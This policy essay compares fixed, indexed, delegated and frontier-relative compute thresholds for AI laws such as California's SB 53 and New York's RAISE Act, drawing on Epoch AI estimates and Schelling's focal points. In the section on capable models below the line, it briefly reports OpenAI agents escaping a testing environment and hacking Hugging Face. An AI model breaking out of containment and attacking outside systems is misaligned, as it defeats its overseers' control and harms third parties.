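# Indexed, delegated and frontier-relative thresholds for regulating advancing AI

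## Why a fixed line for AI goes out of date

A threshold is a line that decides which AI models or companies a rule covers. The best-known thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies from 10^26. A threshold is fixed if changing it requires new legislation or, in a treaty, a ratified amendment. California's is fixed, while the European Commission can revise the EU's. A fixed number of operations goes out of date quickly because companies train models on an ever larger scale, while researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies disagree about what, if anything, should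 replace fixed thresholds.

### What the number measures

A developer trains a language model by running a large body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. A small difference in the exponent is a large difference in compute, since 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

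The compute used in a training run, measured in FLOP, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The developer chooses both numbers before the run starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance. Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this estimate.

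Compute thresholds appeal to legislators largely because compute can be known early, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the best available metric for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it tracks capability and risk, regulators can measure it, developers cannot easily get round it, and it can be known early. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares the thresholds to the standard weights and measures that states once imposed on local trade, and holds that policymakers settled on compute because it made AI "administratively legible". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

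Training compute can stand in for capability as long as the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written before GPT-5 came out, defended compute thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models had so far consistently been the ones that took the most compute to train. The frontier here means the capability level of the most advanced AI models existing at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, instead uses the word for models among the top five by training compute at their release. The two definitions pick out the same models only while compute and capability rise together.

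### Too many models above the line

Companies spend more on training each year, and each dollar buys more computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that, together, these trends increase the compute of the largest training runs 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, the largest run grows tenfold in about eighteen months. In any given year, a few models use close to the most compute and many more use far less. Only the leading models therefore exceed a fixed threshold at first, but the number of new models exceeding it then grows each year.

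This has already happened to a lower threshold, the 10^23 FLOP used in some regulatory frameworks. Epoch AI counted 11 models above it in 2020 and 81 by 2024. In May 2025 Epoch counted at least 324, though some of that increase may reflect better coverage.

Epoch AI's latest list, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 probably fall below it, but Epoch could not confidently rule them out. A rule based only on this threshold treats a model just over it the same as one far above it. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used the most compute, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. Inflection-2 and Aramco Metabrain AI used the least, at 1.0 × 10^25 (a figure its developer reported) and 1.1 × 10^25 respectively.

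The true count today must be higher, because Epoch's list omits unannounced models, counts variants of one base model as a single entry, and predates all 2026 releases. Individual entries are less certain than the total suggests, since many developers publish no compute figures and Epoch has to estimate them, often from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, could therefore be on either side of the EU's line.

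California's higher line is at an earlier stage of the same process. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) both forecast rapid growth in the number of models above such lines. Soon after SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) of "scope creep" as more developers cross a line meant for a few well-resourced ones. Epoch concluded that a regulator will have to either cope with a great many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

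Whether a growing list of covered models is a failure depends on what the rule is for. A model that was worth watching in 2023 is just as capable today, so if the concern is a fixed level of danger, a longer list means only that more people can reach that level. The growth is a defect if the rule is meant for the newest and least understood models, as SB 53 is. The regulator then devotes attention, and small developers devote money, to models that several others overtook long ago.

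### Capable models below the line

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would also let more capable models fall below it, a problem that algorithmic progress already causes. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, such as better training data or model design, that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency triples. A model just under the threshold is now as capable as one that would previously have needed three times the threshold's compute, so the unchanged threshold exempts more capable models than it did before.

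Until late 2026 outsiders had to guess how far this had gone, because the leading companies kept their compute figures secret. On 4 December Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed some of its own. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates had typically been too high. So some of the most capable models in the world fall below the threshold that California set to identify frontier models.

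In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification from Anthropic that the disclosed figure includes the later stages of training as well as the initial run. SB 53 counts those stages too, so the models do not fall below the threshold merely because Anthropic and the law count training differently. Vladimir Nesov commented that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable series, may well have exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under the Californian definition, which requires only one qualifying model, and only its smaller models escape the duties that apply to each model separately.

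Nesov also guessed that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold, a developer could now match it with 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed for a model as capable as Fable would then have fallen from well above California's threshold to the threshold itself within about a year, with no change in the law.

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had assumed, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expects the gap to widen as AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms, since capability could then accelerate without much larger training runs. He still regards compute as a basic resource for AI development, but he concluded that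 rules should be based on more than the size of a single training run, including what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He also said that Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish blamed SB 53's reliance on the 10^26 line for its failure to cover the incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported a vaguer explanation from state officials, who said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the seriousness of the harm as easily as to compute. The episode is good evidence that SB 53 missed something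 important, but weaker evidence that the compute threshold was the reason. OpenAI concluded that the law was too narrow and asked for a tougher version of a statute it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Lowering the line to 10^25 FLOP would cover the many models already above that figure, an objection that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and warned that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.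 Both could be right about whom the line would reach. A revenue test of the kind California uses for its heavier duties would address much of Sacks's complaint, but a fixed compute threshold would still go out of date. No single figure can keep covering both the leaders alone and a given level of capability, because the first requires raising the threshold as budgets grow and the second requires lowering it as methods improve.

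### Duties and red lines

How much a badly placed line matters depends on what happens to developers who cross it. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier obligations, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. A developer may continue its work once it has explained whether and how it handles the risks.

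A red line is an AI behaviour, use or capability level that an agreement prohibits outright. California may end up with both limits on AI development and duties to test and report. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends new duties, such as independent safety testing throughout training and deployment and wider reporting of incidents. It also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Some in the industry have proposed limits too. Kaplan describes a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss (a model's average error at predicting text) and to stay below each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The plan falls short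 of a red line because it is voluntary and its limits are conditional, but it would halt work that SB 53 only requires laboratories to describe.

A misplaced threshold does more harm in a prohibition than in a duty. If a duty threshold is too low, some harmless models go through an unnecessary evaluation, which then shows that they are harmless. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute this way, as a first filter that triggers further scrutiny. A prohibition based on compute alone has no later step to correct a mistake. It bans ordinary research if the threshold is too low, and if the threshold is too high it permits the system its drafters meant to prevent, perhaps irreversibly. The difference grows when a legislature moves the line. Lowering a duty threshold means that more companies write reports, while lowering a red line means that a project that was lawful last month has to stop, possibly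 halfway through training.

Algorithmic progress is a particular problem for prohibitions that rely on inspecting computing facilities. backslashN read Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for most proposed international agreements, which rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than the drafters assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors would be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the disclosure does not establish.

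### Five answers and two costs

Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to include from the outset a way to change a threshold's value and, if necessary, replace its metric. People who accept that a line will go out of date still disagree about who or what should move it, and their views mostly fall into five groups. The first keeps a fixed threshold and leaves every change to legislators or treaty parties. An indexed threshold changes automatically according to a preset formula or schedule. A delegated threshold lets a regulator, committee or other body revise the number within limits set by the law or treaty. A frontier-relative threshold replaces the absolute number with a distance from the most advanced models. A human-baseline threshold compares an AI system with people who have specified skills, tools and time, so the line stays fixed as AI systems approach and pass it.

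Every alternative to the fixed number gives something up, and two losses matter most. The first is predictability, which lets a developer or a state know what the rule will require before committing money. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt under California's current threshold but would be covered under the one Anthropic recommends. If the threshold can change between the purchase of the chips and the end of training, the company cannot plan for either outcome.

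A movable line also weakens a state's consent. A state that ratifies a treaty agrees to particular obligations, usually after its parliament has examined them. If a formula, a committee or a majority of other states can later move the line, the state has still agreed to the procedure, but its consent covers less and less of what it must actually do. Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a technical body later lowers the limit to 10^25. A government with a national programme at 5 × 10^25 would then have to shut it down, even though the programme was lawful when the government signed and its parliament never approved the lower limit.

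## The case for a fixed line that only legislators or treaty parties can change

Defenders of a fixed threshold accept that the number will go out of date in exchange for predictability and consent. They think a company should be able to read its obligations in the statute, and that elected legislators or ratifying states should answer for every change. They also fear that if officials can easily change the threshold, companies and governments will pressure them into doing so.

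### Knowing the rule and who made it

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a company can tell early, without relying on an official's judgement, whether it is a frontier developer and whether the heavier duties apply to it. It becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so it knows its status before anyone else does. The revenue test for the heavier duties uses the preceding calendar year's figure for the company and its affiliates, which they have soon after the year ends.

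When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she complained that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Official discretion can also do serious harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the US government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards. Yet he describes its first use of such a power, against Anthropic's Fable 5, as ad hoc and permanently damaging to relations with allies. That decision concerned a single model, so it is weak evidence about thresholds, but it helps explain why companies want rules that officials cannot change at will.

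A legislature also has to change a threshold in public. Someone introduces a bill, opponents testify against it, members vote under their own names, and voters can remove them. Ratification provides a similar check on treaty changes. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that ratified a limit of 10^26 FLOP could therefore refuse a later limit of 10^25 and keep the terms its parliament approved.

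The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows that states can keep to a fixed number for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, and that limit has never changed. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is more capable each year, while a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974.

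### Schelling on places to stop

The argument about pressure goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same choice without a binding agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which each person picks because it stands out and because they expect the other person to pick it for the same reason. When he asked people to name the same sum of money as everyone else, nearly all named a power of ten.

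Focal points give negotiators a place to stop. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, since both sides see an even split as a natural place to settle. If the negotiator retreats to 49, the other side will expect further concessions.

Schelling saw the same pattern in war. The main powers of the Second World War refrained from using gas against each other's armies, which he considered a largely tacit understanding. An enemy can recognise a limit of "no gas" without negotiation, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons, although small ones could have served some of the same purposes as conventional bombs. Schelling thought that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons held, regardless of the size of the explosion, because everyone could see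 it and had come to expect it.

The same argument supports setting an AI threshold that regulators cannot adjust. Suppose a regulator can revise a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a company asks for 2 × 10^26 so that it can finish a project. A competitor then asks for 3 × 10^26. Each request is a small step from the last, so the regulator has no obvious point at which to refuse. A regulator without the power to agree would not face these requests. Schelling likewise argued that a negotiator with no authority to concede can be in a stronger position than one who has it.

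The analogy has a weakness. The limits that Schelling found most durable separated different kinds of thing, such as gas from explosives or one side of a river from the other, but compute is a continuous quantity, and nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^26 operations. That number stands out only because it is round and other laws use it, and the same is true of the European Union's figure, 10^25. The American dispute has been between those two numbers rather than over something in between, much as Schelling's survey would suggest. Two focal points a factor of ten apart may prevent gradual erosion, but they make any change that does come a very large one. A complete ban on some type of AI system would fit Schelling's account better than a compute limit, if inspectors could tell which systems the ban covered.

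### Three state laws

A threshold is harder to change when jurisdictions agree on it, because a state that changes its own figure gives companies a second rule to follow. New York's original RAISE Act used compute to define the large developers with the heaviest obligations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the legislature replaced that test in 2026 with California's, annual gross revenue above $500 million. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts the compute threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, which also matches California's. ArcaMax reported that a draft federal bill from June 2026 set its revenue threshold at $500 million too.

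Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. An agency ordinarily cannot change a number in the statute it implements, so changing either threshold would probably require another act of the legislature.

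Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as its main distinguishing feature. The General Assembly can amend the law's scope as it can amend any statute. The audit requirement makes the position of the threshold matter more, because a company that crosses it must let an outside auditor examine its work as well as publish documents.

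California came close to letting officials move its line. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), to address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. For the same reason, they also narrowed the bill by raising the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropping all models below the compute threshold.

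The bill's opponents thus won both a higher revenue line and a rule that only the legislature could lower it. This complicates the claim that fixed numbers resist pressure. Fixing a number may protect it from lobbying after the vote, but it also preserves whatever lobbying achieved before. New York's example complicates the claim further, because legislators there narrowed the group with the heaviest duties a few months after the governor signed the law and before it had taken effect. This history better supports the defenders' argument about accountability, because the legislators made each concession in the text of a bill, where anyone could see it.

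### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 but warned that its compute threshold might miss some powerful models. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June mainly for the US federal government, covers developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

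The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that still has few customers, which under SB 53 has only the lighter duties, however large its models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had argued for regulating companies solely on their annual spending on AI research or compute, rather than on the properties of any one model. A spending test does not exempt a company for finding a more efficient way to train. But as with other fixed numbers, ordinary spending on AI may grow past the threshold.

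On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm.

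David Sacks attacked the bill from the other side the next day. In a post excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but predicted that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

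A start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported using about 31 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 8 million chip-hours, or some $16 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. But compute is only one of the two conditions in Anthropic's framework. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt however much compute it used. If the bill keeps both conditions, it would apply only to large companies.

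Sacks's objection is harder to answer because he says "eventually." Many established software companies may one day earn $500 million a year from AI products while training models that are years behind the leaders. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so the number of covered companies would rise. Congress could also lower or remove the revenue condition later, leaving the compute threshold to determine which companies are covered.

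Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the wider criticism within days. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework's ideas as a bill, and that Anthropic had shown the draft to a few congressional offices. Cimino promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws. He defended the draft's "risk thresholds", the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model, by saying they came directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

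In the framework, Anthropic ties the thresholds, including the compute number, to its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and it expects the compute required to fall. Sacks instead compares 10^25 with the compute behind today's leading models and finds it far too low. Both are sensible ways to set a threshold, but they lead to different thresholds. Schelling's argument does not help to choose between them, because it is a reason to keep a conspicuous number once legislators have adopted it.

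### Delay, reviews and expiry dates

The main objection to a fixed line is that legislatures are slow. In California, for example, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. If legislators then pass an ordinary bill in 2027, it will take effect in January 2028, some 27 months after Newsom signed the original law. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, the largest training runs would become about thirty times larger over those 27 months.

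The delay does more harm where a federal law prevents states from acting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the leaked draft "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, whom Hashim quotes, said that a federal law that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The draft was also more rigid than the framework behind it, which would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year and perhaps make some rules, subject to safeguards against abuse.

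New York settled its amendments about three months after the original signing, which shows that a legislature can act quickly when it wants to. But the governor and legislature had already agreed to make changes, and they could model the new wording on California's. Slow procedure is therefore only part of the problem, because legislators may also have little reason to return to a subject they dealt with last year.

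A mandatory review, like the yearly one in SB 53, gives legislators a regular occasion to update the threshold. The Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. Orrick thought this could let the law evolve with the industry. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* was more cautious, arguing that the law's value will depend on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier.

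The first recommendations are still to come. The State of California's register of agency reports listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August 2026. The California Department of Technology said it would review only public input received before 1 June, six months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used.

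That disclosure makes the department's task harder. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that laws state their purpose to guide whoever updates a definition, and that the updater have the necessary information and expertise. SB 53 states that its definition should cover models at the frontier and that the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would now serve the first aim but work against the second, unless the legislature also exempted smaller companies from the lighter duties.

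The legislature does not have to vote on the department's recommendations. If legislators ignore the report, the threshold stays at 10^26, so a review duty makes delay more visible without preventing it.

A sunset clause is stronger because the law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes one in the June 2026 federal draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. The draft's transparency and auditing requirements and its freeze on the broadest state powers would end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

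Expiry gives bargaining power to anyone willing to let the law end. If only the safety duties expired, companies could refuse to support renewal until Congress raised the thresholds. The June draft reduces this problem by ending the limits on the states at the same time. If the law lapsed, companies would face state regulation again and supporters of strong state laws would lose the federal duties, so both have some reason to negotiate. If they fail to agree, though, the federal duties would end, perhaps when models are far more dangerous than when Congress passed the law.

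The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970, similarly required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the decision to obtain commitments from those that had them, including one to complete a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996. The parties then extended the treaty indefinitely and have not had to decide again since.

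## The case for a line that moves by formula

With an indexed threshold, legislators or treaty parties vote once, on a formula, and the line then moves every year even if they deadlock or never return to the subject. Lobbyists have only that one decision to influence, and they must take a side before they know whose models the line will catch five years later. Anyone with the formula and the latest figures can work out next year's line, which nobody can do if a committee is going to choose it.

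### Mergers and banks

American merger law already works this way. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the government and wait before completing it. According to Mondaq's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds Fees Announced* (2026), Congress amended the law in 2000 to adjust the size thresholds every year by the change in gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce. The formula is simple:

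new threshold = original threshold × (latest GNP ÷ GNP in the base year)

Notices from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no choice about the size of the increases, put an original threshold of $50 million at $133.9 million in 2026, and one of $200 million at $535.5 million. Much Shelist's *2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Revisions Announced by FTC* (2026) shows all the thresholds rising together, by just under 6 per cent in each of the last two years.

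Bank regulators use prices instead. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, recently indexed a range of its thresholds to a consumer price index. According to RegAlert (2025), it adjusts them every two years, or sooner if cumulative inflation passes 8 per cent. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), the agency rounds each result to two significant digits and publishes it without inviting public comment. An older rule on lending to local communities has a similar adjustment every year. Under that rule, the FDIC announced that a "small bank" in 2026 would be one with assets below $1.649 billion.

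The merger threshold is indexed to GNP, which grows with output as well as prices, so the size at which a merger requires notification stays roughly constant relative to the whole economy. The FDIC's stated aim in *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* is to preserve thresholds in real terms, so a bank that grows faster than prices will eventually cross one. The choice of index changes these thresholds by a few percentage points a year, but for AI the same kind of choice determines whether the threshold rises or falls.

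### What the formula holds constant

Suppose legislators want the line to keep marking the same level of capability. If better methods make training more efficient by a factor of a each year, then after t years a developer needs only 1/a^t as much compute to reach that level. A line that starts at T0 must therefore fall:

T(t) = T0 / a^t

Suppose instead that they want the law to keep covering roughly the same few companies. If the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the line must rise at the same rate:

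T(t) = T0 × g^t

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 since 2020, slightly above the organisation's earlier estimate of 4.6. A central estimate for a is 6. If both lines start at 10^26 FLOP, after two years the falling line reaches 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, and the rising line reaches 25 × 10^26, or 2.5 × 10^27, which is 900 times higher. At the efficiency of Llama 3.1's training and a chip rental price of $2 an hour, a run at the lower line would cost about $4.5 million and a run at the upper one about $4 billion.

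Researchers have argued for moving the threshold both up and down. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wanted companies to notify the government before frontier training runs and eventually perhaps to obtain its approval. He described the 10^26 threshold as "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He gave no formula, but he thought the largest run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030. A threshold that kept pace would have to rise by the same factor. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a treaty that prohibits training above a compute threshold. He argues that the threshold has to come down if developers learn to train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold.

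Belfield wants to exempt everyone behind the leaders, while Barnett wants to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of danger. A law that combined the two aims would soon make its own reporting rule redundant. If a reporting line started at 10^26 and rose fivefold a year, and a prohibition started at 10^27 and fell sixfold a year, they would cross after about eight months, and every model large enough to need a report would from then on be illegal.

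Belfield's version depends on compute continuing to drive progress, and he acknowledged that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. Anthropic's disclosure weakens his case. Had California raised its line fivefold each year from the signing of SB 53 in September 2025, the line would have reached 5 × 10^26 by September 2026, about the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, and Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10^26. On those figures, Anthropic would have fallen outside the law, even though the formula was meant to keep the leading companies covered.

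### How fast methods improve

A falling line needs a value for *a*, and researchers disagree widely about it. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how that range affects a line that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Line after one year | Line after two years | Gap from the rising line (g = 5) after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 225 times |
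| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 times |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 90,000 times |

The lowest and highest estimates of the annual factor, 3 and 60, differ by a factor of 20, so the resulting lines differ by a factor of 400 after two years and 8,000 after three. If the true factor is 3 and the drafters choose 60, then within two years the law would cover training runs that cost about $45,000. If the true factor is 60 and they choose 3, developers could train models far beyond the intended capability without crossing the line.

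The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training recipe. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

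Because k is in an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. Estimates based on Llama 2 alone give a fourfold yearly gain, and those based on Llama 3.1 alone give a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

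The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours strict limits on AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, the median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

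The older estimate of 3 used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the initial training run. MIRI's figure also includes later training, and it measures how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. A threshold meant to hold capability constant has to track that amount, so MIRI's figure is more relevant than the older one, though not more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

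There may not even be a single correct value of a. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Improvements of this kind, which help more at larger scales, accounted for close to 90 per cent of the efficiency gains that the study could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, though, a formula with a constant a would probably lower the line too fast, because the gains would shrink as the line moved down to smaller training runs.

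The rising line has a much firmer basis. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for g, which puts the line between 1.6 × 10^27 and 3.6 × 10^27 after two years. A drafter could tolerate an error of that size. It is therefore far easier to write a formula that keeps the number of regulated companies small than one that keeps a dangerous capability above the line.

### What the formula could follow

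The simplest index is a statutory schedule that lists a threshold for each year. Companies would know the 2030 threshold today and nobody would have to measure anything, but correcting a bad forecast would require new legislation. Using a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency each year would correct the forecast as evidence came in. But companies would not know the threshold beyond the next update, and revising the estimate from 6 to 10 would move it for reasons that had more to do with statistics than with AI.

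Hardware prices are easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. A line that rose at that rate would reach 2.2 × 10^26 after two years, and the real cost of a training run that reached it would stay about the same. This index would protect small developers who never spend that much. But training costs at the frontier are growing 3.5-fold a year, so more and more companies would cross the line. The index would also move unevenly, because performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

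Legislators could use a capability index instead of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmark scores into one scale. A threshold set at a fixed score would stay at the same capability level without any estimate of a. But a model can be scored only after it has been trained, which is too late for a prohibition on training.

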